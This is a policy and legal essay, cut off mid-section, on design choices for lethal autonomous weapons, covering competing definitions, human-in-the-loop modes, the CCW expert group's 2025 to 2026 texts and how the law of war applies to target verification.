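# Design principles for lethal autonomous weapons

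## What is an autonomous weapon, and what do its designers decide?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. People build the weapon, choose what kind of thing it should strike and switch it on, but nobody picks the particular radar, missile or vehicle that it hits. The weapon's sensors register heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and its software compares those readings with a target profile, the stored set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. A close enough match triggers the strike.

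Autonomous weapons don't require artificial intelligence, and some are old. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the humanitarian rules of war, counts even the land mine as an "unsophisticated" autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Navies have used radar-guided guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically since the early 1980s. More recently, machine learning has made it possible to recognise targets in more changeable surroundings, which will probably spread such weapons to more kinds of target and place, according to Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. To a sensor, many more things resemble an armoured vehicle on a country road than resemble an incoming missile over the open sea.

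International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Three of its duties matter most for design. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take feasible care to spare civilians, which includes checking that the target is a military objective.

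Governments disagree about whether to ban autonomous weapons, regulate them or rely on existing law. Meanwhile, engineers and officials are writing specifications, guided by one principle or another: legal compliance, human control, least harm, human dignity, accountability, reliability, military need or strategic stability. To see what any of these principles would change, readers need to know what counts as an autonomous weapon and which choices its designers face.

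### Three definitions

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Under its 2023 text, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to" engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The wording may change, because the White House told the Pentagon in a mid-2026 memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the legal and policy site Just Security.

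The ICRC also defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, and it adds how a strike is triggered. Once activated, the weapon strikes when information from its environment matches a generalised target profile, so the user does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will hit, when or where. This definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already designated.

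The third definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and works by consensus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the group's members have two more years to develop an instrument, whose legal force is still undecided. UN texts call the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The Chair's draft of June 2026, which Sari quotes, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator intervening. In September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the Chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function makes any difference. The group had considered proposals based on purpose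 or primary function and had not adopted them. It then adopted its report by consensus, as a later United Nations transcript confirms.

These definitions are similar, but they can classify the same weapon differently. One example is the Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril. Just Security describes it as able to carry out an entire mission by itself, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. Under the GGE Chair's reading, a drone with that ability is an autonomous weapon, however its crew uses it. Under the ICRC's definition, it is not one while a person approves each strike, because the environment alone does not trigger the force. The American definition could support either classification, because "can select and engage" refers to ability while "is intended to" refers to purpose. Just Security concludes that the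 Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one.

Whether the Altius has the relevant capability depends on how its designers build the approval step. The drone plainly has it if the step is a setting in a menu, but one could argue that it doesn't if the step is a lock that no crew can remove. The main advantage of a capability test is that it is harder to get around by adding a line to the operating manual. But it also covers weapons that soldiers may never use without approving every shot.

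All three definitions exclude weapons sent against a target that a person has selected, but it is unclear how specific that selection must be. The Pentagon's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. The GGE Chair gave a similar example, in which a weapon is not autonomous if personnel have themselves determined the group of targets, but is autonomous if it finds its own targets within a category. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle how tightly bounded the group must be, so it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, they are doing something very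 close to selecting targets.

Sari explains the trouble well. Selecting a target involves several steps. In NATO's targeting procedure, political leaders first decide which sets of targets may be attacked. Staff then gather intelligence on candidates, check that each is a lawful military objective, and rank them. Before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. An autonomous weapon performs only a late part of this work, matching a candidate against a profile that people wrote. Both human and machine therefore select, and Sari would base the definition on how they divide the work. Delegates ran into the same problem in September 2025, when they argued over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* ranks this dispute among the most debated of that week. In December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's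 *Rolling Text* (2025) restored the word and specified that a weapon does not fall outside the characterisation merely because an operator set the parameters of its targets.

Software that only advises is not an autonomous weapon. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that detects and labels objects in video and satellite images, can influence a decision to attack, but it applies no force, and there is at least one person between its output and any strike.

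### In, on and out of the loop

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each engagement. It has a human on the loop if a person watches and engagements go ahead unless that person stops them. It has a human out of the loop if nobody can intervene after activation. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, because it can strike without a person's approval.

"In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe ways of running a weapon more than kinds of weapon. A human is in the loop if the weapon needs their approval to strike after it has matched something to its target profile, on the loop if they can only object, and out of the loop if they can do neither. The sensors, target profile and explosive may be the same in all three cases. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but its crews reportedly run it with one in the loop.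 The mode can also change unintentionally in mid-flight. A person supervising by radio is out of the loop once the radio fails, unless the designers have made the weapon stop when that happens.

Public statements blur the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same article, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes revised American targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person monitoring such a system is not in the loop, and is on the loop only if they have the means and the time to stop an action the AI has started.

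Known weapons fall at different points on this range. Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships at close range, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result without operator input during the engagement. Sailors can suspend or cancel its fire, so the human is on the loop. They have little time to do so, but the targets are missiles and aircraft, and civilians are seldom nearby.

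The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the strike. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect and attack enemy radars. Its crew chooses the type of target (radar emitters) and the area to search. A radar emission then triggers the attack without anyone in the crew having examined it. Just Security considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If the crew has no way to call it back, the human is out of the loop.

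Remotely piloted drones with automated terminal guidance belong at the other end. With earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, an operator flew the munition, selected the target and gave up control only for the final dive, when the guidance could keep pursuing the target even if the data link broke. Because a person chose the target, a human was in the loop, and the ICRC would not call the weapon autonomous. But the more a drone decides after the last human command, the less that command resembles the choice of a target. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their course after losing the signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

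### A weapon for stopping armoured vehicles

A hypothetical example illustrates the choices designers make. An army wants to halt armoured vehicles that are crossing a stretch of countryside. It commissions a loitering weapon that a crew launches towards a chosen area. The weapon circles there for a limited time, compares its sensor data with a target profile for armoured vehicles, and can strike one vehicle, once. A radio link connects it to an operator unless someone jams the signal. If it finds no match before its time runs out, it ends the mission without striking.

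If the operator must pick out one vehicle on a screen and order the strike, the weapon is remotely controlled with some automated help. It is autonomous under all three definitions if the order is to strike any armoured vehicle in the area and nobody has to approve the target it selects. Such weapons may already exist. Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. That account comes from an adversary in wartime and deserves some caution.

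The example is also useful because it is moderately difficult. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target humans directly and restricting all others to military objectives by nature, which are things that are military in themselves, such as warships, rather than because of how they are used. A tank would normally qualify and an armoured ambulance would not, but a sensor may have trouble telling them apart.

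The designers of this weapon, together with the officials who instruct them, have at least nine things to settle.

| Decision | What it settles for the armoured-vehicle weapon |
|---|---|
| Target profile | Which sensor readings count as an armoured vehicle, and which civilian or medical vehicles could produce the same readings |
| Confidence required before engagement | How close the match must be before the weapon may strike |
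| Operating limits | The type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements within which the weapon may act |
| What the operator sees | Live images, a symbol on a map, a confidence figure, or nothing |
| Time allowed for a veto | How long a person has to stop the strike once the weapon has selected a vehicle |
| Behaviour when the link fails | Whether the weapon carries on, holds its fire or ends the mission |
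| Deactivation | How a person can call off the mission, and how an unused weapon becomes harmless |
| Learning after fielding | Whether the software in use may come to differ from the software that testers examined |
| Record-keeping | Which readings, matches and human commands remain available to an investigator |

Each of these choices should take account of the others. An example with invented figures shows how the first three interact. Suppose an area holds 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones. At the chosen level of confidence, the weapon matches 90% of the armoured vehicles and wrongly matches 2% of the civilian ones, which gives 9 correct matches and 4 false ones. If it strikes the first match it comes across, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is about 4 in 13, or 31%. If the same weapon is used in an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, there are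 still 9 correct matches but 20 false ones, and the chance rises to 20 in 29, or 69%. An error rate that looks excellent in a specification can therefore be intolerable in a populated district, so the operating limits matter as much for distinction as the quality of the recognition. A stricter confidence requirement would also reduce false matches, but the weapon would miss more armoured vehicles, which is a serious drawback for an army under attack. Even perfect recognition of a tank would not detect a family sheltering beside it, and the risk to them is a matter of proportionality.

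The provisions for human control depend on each other. A long veto period is useless if an enemy jams the link or the operator's screen shows the same symbol for a tank and a tractor. Designers who want a person on the loop must therefore decide what the weapon does when it loses contact with that person. If it holds its fire, the enemy can disarm it by jamming. If it carries on, it operates with no human in or on the loop, in conditions that a capable enemy will try to create.

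A weapon can learn after fielding in two ways. An army might update the software between missions, and someone must then judge whether the earlier test results still apply. Or the weapon's functioning might change after an attack has begun. The ICRC considers the second case especially serious because the user can no longer foresee where the weapon will apply force, and it concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. If so, IHL forbids them, however carefully a commander uses them.

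The Kargu-2 shows why record-keeping belongs among the nine. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of this Turkish drone against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. A strike looks the same from the ground whether or not a person ordered it. Investigators may have no way to tell whether someone did unless the designers made the system keep a record and the army that used the system is willing to show it.

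## Which principles have states and armed forces adopted?

In 2010 Philip Alston, then UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed safety standards for lethal autonomous weapons, tests of their reliability and performance, and arrangements for investigation and accountability. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the diplomacy that followed. Campaigners called for a treaty ban in 2012, Alston's successor urged national moratoriums in 2013, and experts from the CCW's member states began to meet in 2014. Those states set up the GGE in 2016, and it adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. Armed forces, alliances and summits have since issued their own.

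### Five lists of principles

Some entries in these lists forbid a weapon or a use. Others name a property the weapon should have, such as reliability, or set a procedure, such as a legal review. Engineers can test a property once someone has said how to measure it, but they can check a procedure only through its records. A prohibition helps them only if it describes the forbidden weapon precisely enough for a designer to recognise it before it is built.

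The GGE's 11 principles contain little that an engineer could test. The group affirmed that IHL applies to all weapons, that humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that people and machines should interact in ways that keep the weapon's use lawful. It also called for legal review of new weapons, risk assessment during design and testing, and attention to hacking and theft. Three of the principles concern the talks more than the weapons. Under these, delegates should not treat machines as people or hinder peaceful uses of autonomy, and should regard the CCW as a suitable forum. None of the 11 principles prohibits a weapon that was lawful before. Blanchard and Goussac note that the group left open whether states needed a treaty, a political declaration or only a clearer account of existing law.

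The US Defense Department adopted five principles for all its uses of AI in February 2020, and Directive 3000.09 applies them to autonomous weapons that use AI. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that staff must exercise judgment and care, and "equitable" means that they take steps to reduce unintended bias. "Traceable" means that auditors should be able to inspect the methods, data sources and documents behind a system. A weapon could fully meet this principle without recording why it struck a particular vehicle. A reliable system has well-defined uses, and testers have examined its safety, security and effectiveness within them. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

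NATO's six principles, adopted in 2021, are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the American five. The main additions are an explicit duty to follow the law and the word "explainability", which NATO defines loosely as being appropriately understandable and transparent.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding and consists mostly of procedures. It calls on states to conduct legal reviews of weapons, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential systems, and train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It also calls on states to check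 that the critical safety features of systems that keep updating themselves after fielding have not degraded.

The newest list of principles comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which began in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a text covering human responsibility, chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training, but the United States and China did not.

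| List | New prohibitions | Properties of the weapon | Procedures for people | What an engineer could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE guiding principles (2019) | None | Security against hacking and theft | Legal review, risk assessment, responsible chain of command | Resistance to intrusion |
| US Defense Department (2020) | None | Reliable, traceable, governable, low in bias | Judgment and care, audits | Performance in defined uses, deactivation, differences in error rates |
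| NATO (2021) | None | The American properties, plus explainable | Certification, clear human responsibility | The same, plus whether users interpret outputs correctly |
| Political Declaration (2023) | None | Well-defined uses, safeguards against failure | Legal review, senior oversight, training | Deactivation, and whether updates weaken safety features |
| A Coruña summit text (2026) | None | Few | Risk assessment, testing, training, chain of command | Whatever standard each state sets |

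The right-hand column makes the lists look a little more exact than they are, because none of them supplies a figure. A government can therefore endorse every list and still set every threshold itself. Suppose an army tells the designers of the armoured-vehicle weapon to make it governable. They can build an abort command and measure how often it works, but the army must still decide whether 95 successes in 100 is enough, at what distance, and how quickly the weapon has to break off. The designers can also measure bias, for instance as a higher rate of false matches among the farm vehicles of one region than another, but the army must choose how large a gap to tolerate. There is no test at all for "appropriate" judgment and care.

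### The draft of December 2025, box by box

The GGE's drafts became far more specific. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, and delegates revised it over two and a half years. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 has five boxes. Consensus on them was provisional because delegates had agreed that no part would be final until the whole text was.

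Box I characterises the weapons. Besides the wording discussed in the previous section, it does not exclude a system just because its users can employ it without killing anyone, for example to damage objects. The text would therefore cover the armoured-vehicle weapon even if it struck only empty vehicles. The box also allows states to exclude certain types of system later.

Box II restates existing law. IHL applies fully to the development and use of LAWS, and it binds states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". Designers may therefore write software that helps a commander to meet a legal duty, but they can't transfer the duty to the software.

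Box III contains most of what a designer would use, and it opens with prohibitions. States may not use LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that otherwise cannot be used in compliance with IHL. They also may not direct LAWS at civilians, or use them if the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. States are also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures. These prohibitions mostly apply states' existing legal obligations to a new kind of weapon.

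The same box then requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whose meaning occupies a later section, and lists measures for achieving it. Several correspond to the design decisions in the armoured-vehicle example:

- States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person, including through machine learning in real time.
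- People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it should destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- States should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

An engineer could test most of these by checking whether the weapon stops at the boundary, ends its mission on time and has the same parameters after a flight as before. But the "and/or" means that a weapon no one can recall would still conform if it neutralised itself at the end of its flight, so the measure permits a human out of the loop. The box ends by requiring states to take all this into account in "design, development, and use".

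Box IV covers what states should do before and between missions. States should conduct legal reviews, and should review again any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A new target profile sent to the armoured-vehicle weapon after a month of fighting would probably require another review, so someone has to track which version each weapon has. States should also test in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and take measures against data bias and automation bias.

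Box V, on responsibility, says states must ensure that individuals are accountable for how they use these weapons, and must have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. To support this, states should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. The text does not require the weapon to record anything, so investigators of a strike like the one attributed to the Kargu-2 might have no data to work with.

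The draft also does not specify how confident a match must be, how much time a person should have for a veto, or what the weapon should do when its radio link fails. Delegates may have thought such details unsuitable for a diplomatic text, and no single figure would suit every weapon.

### What changed by September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 5 September 2026. According to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to it. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, credits the report with characterising the weapons, affirming the need for human control and judgment, and restricting systems that cannot comply with the law. But it objects that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability,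 explainability and traceability.

Whether these count as losses depends on which draft is used as the baseline. The December text includes "design, development, and use" and "ethical considerations" but not the other four terms. Those must have been added later, because campaigners were defending them by 1 September. A statement in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to keep provisions that would make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

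Delegates probably removed all four terms in the last two days before adoption. On 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that he had kept one paragraph even though some delegations objected that its terms were not agreed under IHL and had no shared interpretation. He did not name the terms, but the description fits these four, and Armenia thanked him that morning for retaining safeguards on reliability.

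*Design and development.* Without the December sentence, the agreed duties fall mainly on the state that reviews a weapon and on the people who use it. They affect a manufacturer through a contract or a failed legal review. The engineering need remains, since no commander can cap the number of engagements of a weapon that cannot count them. But someone may now raise it only after the hardware exists and changes are expensive. The deletion was also limited. Türkiye's closing statement shows that legal reviews stayed in, and the Chair still describes measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

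A second change affects manufacturers more directly. On 3 September the Chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing, acquisition and transfer, the only one with an instruction to states not to build unlawful weapons, whether or not they were ever fired. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

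*Ethical considerations.* Under the December text, the human who assessed an attack's legality was also to give due regard to ethics. That wording has since been deleted. Engineers couldn't have tested for it, but it could have influenced what an operator is shown. If the armoured-vehicle weapon finds a tank whose crew is abandoning the fight and driving home, the tank may well remain a lawful target. An officer who checks only legality needs to see the vehicle's type and surroundings. An officer who may spare the crew for moral reasons also needs to see which way they are heading and have time to think about it. The deletion therefore removes an argument for paying for the better display. The CCW's preamble still appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

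*Predictability and reliability.* A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it consistently does what they intend under stated conditions. A weapon known to miss a third of its targets could be predictable but unreliable. The predictability requirement seems to have survived in different words. According to the United Nations transcript, on the last evening Türkiye still counted the paragraph on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit among the mandatory ones. Reliability is less well protected, because users can anticipate that a weapon will often fail and still field it, so designers lose an explicit reason to reduce the failure rate.

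*Explainability.* An explainable weapon would let people find out why it matched a particular vehicle to its profile. The final report instead requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances, according to the Chair's summary to the United Nations preparatory meeting. This requirement is easier to meet. For example, trials might show that a recognition system confuses tractors with tanks in fog about once in 50 encounters. A crew can understand and plan around that figure without anyone knowing which features of a tractor cause the error. Designers may therefore use opaque machine learning as long as they know how it behaves. The drawback is that they may not foresee errors in conditions that the trials missed, which an explanation might have revealed.

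A traceability clause was the most likely way to require weapons to keep the records investigators need. The duty to investigate possible violations was in the December draft, and the Chair's summary still lists measures on responsibility and accountability, but neither mentions such records.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the final text refers only to IHL and no longer to international law as a whole. The Chair's summary uses the slightly wider phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". With either wording, the text gives little guidance to a firm that sells the same system to an army and a border police force, because human rights law governs the police's use of force outside armed conflict.

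Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes, but does not match each deletion to a state. If Washington opposed "reliable" and "traceable", it opposed two words from its own 2020 list. That would be awkward but not incoherent, because a government can revise its own policy and may not want the same words in a text that could become a treaty. The deletions therefore change less for American and NATO suppliers than for suppliers whose governments have no such list.

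The remaining elements are not binding in themselves. Türkiye stated for the record that they create no new obligations, that "must" refers only to obligations each state already has, and that nothing in the report requires constant human control or the sharing of source code and training data. Switzerland and Austria, which wanted more, called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis for moving forward.

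### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh five-yearly review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. A group of governmental experts now has a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is one option, Anews reported.

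Russia had set out its case at the preparatory meeting in September. It holds that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and believes that LAWS could reduce civilian harm in war. It accepts that human control matters but would let each state decide on its form. If LAWS would reduce civilian harm, that is a serious argument against a general ban, but a poor one against requiring an abort command or a time limit, because an accurate weapon can have both. Russia also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. In November it dragged out the talks to prevent tighter limits, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays the Guardian.

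The United States also opposed binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient. Britain and China were more cautious in September. Britain wanted a new mandate that would build on the report and keep the consensus behind it, and China wanted one that all parties could accept.

Supporters of a treaty argue that it is urgent and would make the law clearer. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year negotiating mandate before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. The three groups fear unlawful killings, biased algorithms and an erosion of accountability. Austria warned in September that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. Differing interpretations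 are also a concern for designers, since a firm that supplies two armies may have to build for two meanings of "control". However, a protocol binds only the states that join it, and Russia and the United States might stay out.

Counts of those supporters vary with the proposal. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. LB.ua reports that more than 100 states support a new treaty. The Red Cross says 163 backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument, which could be non-binding. The CCW decides by consensus, so none of these majorities could secure a decision at the conference.

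The Red Cross saw the outcome as a missed opportunity. It wants a binding instrument soon because it sees growing risks from AI-enabled weapons, and it wants the instrument to prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and stressed that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Secretary-General, however, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

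Blanchard and Goussac advised states to build on the rolling text whatever they thought of its eventual legal status, and designers could sensibly do the same. An army that orders a loitering weapon now may well field it before the experts report in 2028. Its engineers must therefore decide about the abort command, the time limit and the event log before they know whether any of these will become compulsory. All three are cheaper to include at the start than to add to weapons already in storage.

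## Does the law of war already tell designers what to build?

Russia and the United States hold that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Their view implies that designers should build only weapons that soldiers can use in compliance with IHL. This principle is attractive because IHL already binds every army, applies to any technology, and concerns what happens to people rather than how software works. States in the GGE agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about how it applies, which an engineer needs to know to choose a confidence setting.

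The three main duties translate into requirements roughly as follows.

| Duty | Who bears it | When they must meet it | For the machine | For the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack | At the moment of each strike | A target profile that fits only lawful targets, and sensors good enough to apply it | Knowledge of what else in the area could trigger a strike |
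| Proportionality | Those who plan, decide on or launch the attack | Before the attack, and again if circumstances change | Sensors that detect civilians nearby, or limits that keep the weapon away from them | A current view of what destroying the target would achieve |
| Precautions | Those who plan or decide on the attack | From planning until the strike | Reliable sensor data and an abort command | Time, information and means to intervene |

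### How sure is sure enough?

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, but a civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned contributes only while it is carrying troops, and a sensor may detect no difference once they have got out. In the ICRC's example, a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks used by fleeing civilians.

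The armoured-vehicle weapon has the easier kind of target, but its designers still need to know how close a match must be. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to presume that a person or object is civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't specify how much doubt, and Sari shows that states have set different thresholds. Britain's manual applies the presumption only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. An ICRC commentary says attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, which many lawyers reject as unrealistic in war.

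In the earlier example with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, a match was right 69% of the time. That meets the "more likely than not" test, but few people would call it reasonable certainty. With 1,000 civilian vehicles in the area, a match is right only 31% of the time and fails both tests. The weapon might fail even in the first case on the ICRC's reading, because the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

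Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm an error would do. That seems right, but it doesn't give designers a number. The best they can do is make the threshold adjustable, measure the error rates at each setting, and let a commander choose.

IHL is much firmer about weapons that nobody can direct. The ICRC compares using a weapon to blind firing if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, because a commander may be able to forecast their collective behavior only as probabilities. Designers can act on this rule, but it excludes only the worst designs and gives little guidance on choosing among the rest.

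### Can anyone verify a target before the weapon has found it?

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. The rule is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty. Britain's manual applies it to everyone with discretion over an attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An attacker who checks properly and is still wrong has not necessarily broken the rule.

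Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on that kind of object, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one in question, which he calls individuation. In a planned air strike, the crew does this last task just before firing. With an autonomous weapon, no crew member observes the target at that point.

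The ICRC's solution is to require the legal assessment before activation. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the user must ensure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC reasons that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, and by definition nobody intervenes after activation. The law on mines offers some support, because several of the rules on attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

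Sari replies that users cannot complete the duty when they activate the weapon, because the duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will strike. An officer may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that does not establish that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher rather than a lorry. At activation the weapon has not yet detected an object to classify, so part of the duty remains until it does, and by then only the machine is sensing the object.

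The size of that part depends on the design. Sari illustrates this with two configurations based on real weapons, one of which resembles the Harpy. People decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set the certainty required for a match. The machine then compares the signals it detects with the library and picks out a particular emitter. Its share of the verification is modest because the emission that identifies the radar also defines the category of lawful targets. It also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting before impact.

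The other configuration resembles the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that uses machine learning to recognise targets. In standard use a pilot chooses the type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Its manufacturer says that whether the bomb may strike something else if it cannot find its assigned target is a matter for the user's policy and rules of engagement. Sari imagines a wider use, in which the weapon searches an area for both mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds, follows one of them and strikes. People still define the categories and thresholds, but the machine does more of the verification:

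- It recognises objects by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how well the two correspond.
- It must keep track of the same object between detection and impact.
- If it adjusts its own target profiles, it may begin to change the legal category that people gave it.

The armoured-vehicle weapon is closer to this second configuration. Its designers would need to test whether the features it has learned separate tanks from armoured ambulances, make sure it does not switch to another vehicle when two pass each other, and prevent the profile from changing in flight.

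Sari also argues that under the ICRC's position no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because only people may make the legal determinations and they must make all of them before activation. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari would instead let a machine perform any part of verification that it can perform to the standard the law sets for people. Article 57 names the people who bear the duty without specifying what instruments they may use. In his view, a weapon that holds its fire below a set level of confidence is applying the presumption of civilian status.

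He thinks the law still limits commanders' discretion. If people could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the machine, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires them to take part, other things being equal. But the law would not require human checking if it would slow the attack so much that its military advantage disappeared.

The ICRC has a possible answer to the charge of impossibility. If a commander has good evidence that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, and that no others can arrive within the hour, the commander has strong grounds for classifying whatever the weapon finds there as an enemy warship, without knowing which ship it will be. But those grounds weaken as time passes, and the duty to verify lasts until the strike. The answer therefore works best for small areas, short missions and a few distinctive kinds of target, which are the limits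 the ICRC already recommends.

The two readings are also closer in practice than they look. The ICRC says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, and it wants people to be able to supervise and stop the weapon, so it too expects the work of complying with the law to continue after launch. The main practical difference is in the evidence a designer most needs. On the ICRC's reading, this is evidence that the operating limits exclude unlawful strikes, while on Sari's it could be evidence that the onboard check is good enough. A designer who doesn't know which reading a future court or customer will adopt would be wise to gather both.

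### The value of a target changes with the battle

Both sides of the proportionality comparison can change after launch. Civilians move, which changes the expected harm. The military advantage, which must be concrete and direct, can also change, even if the target does not move.

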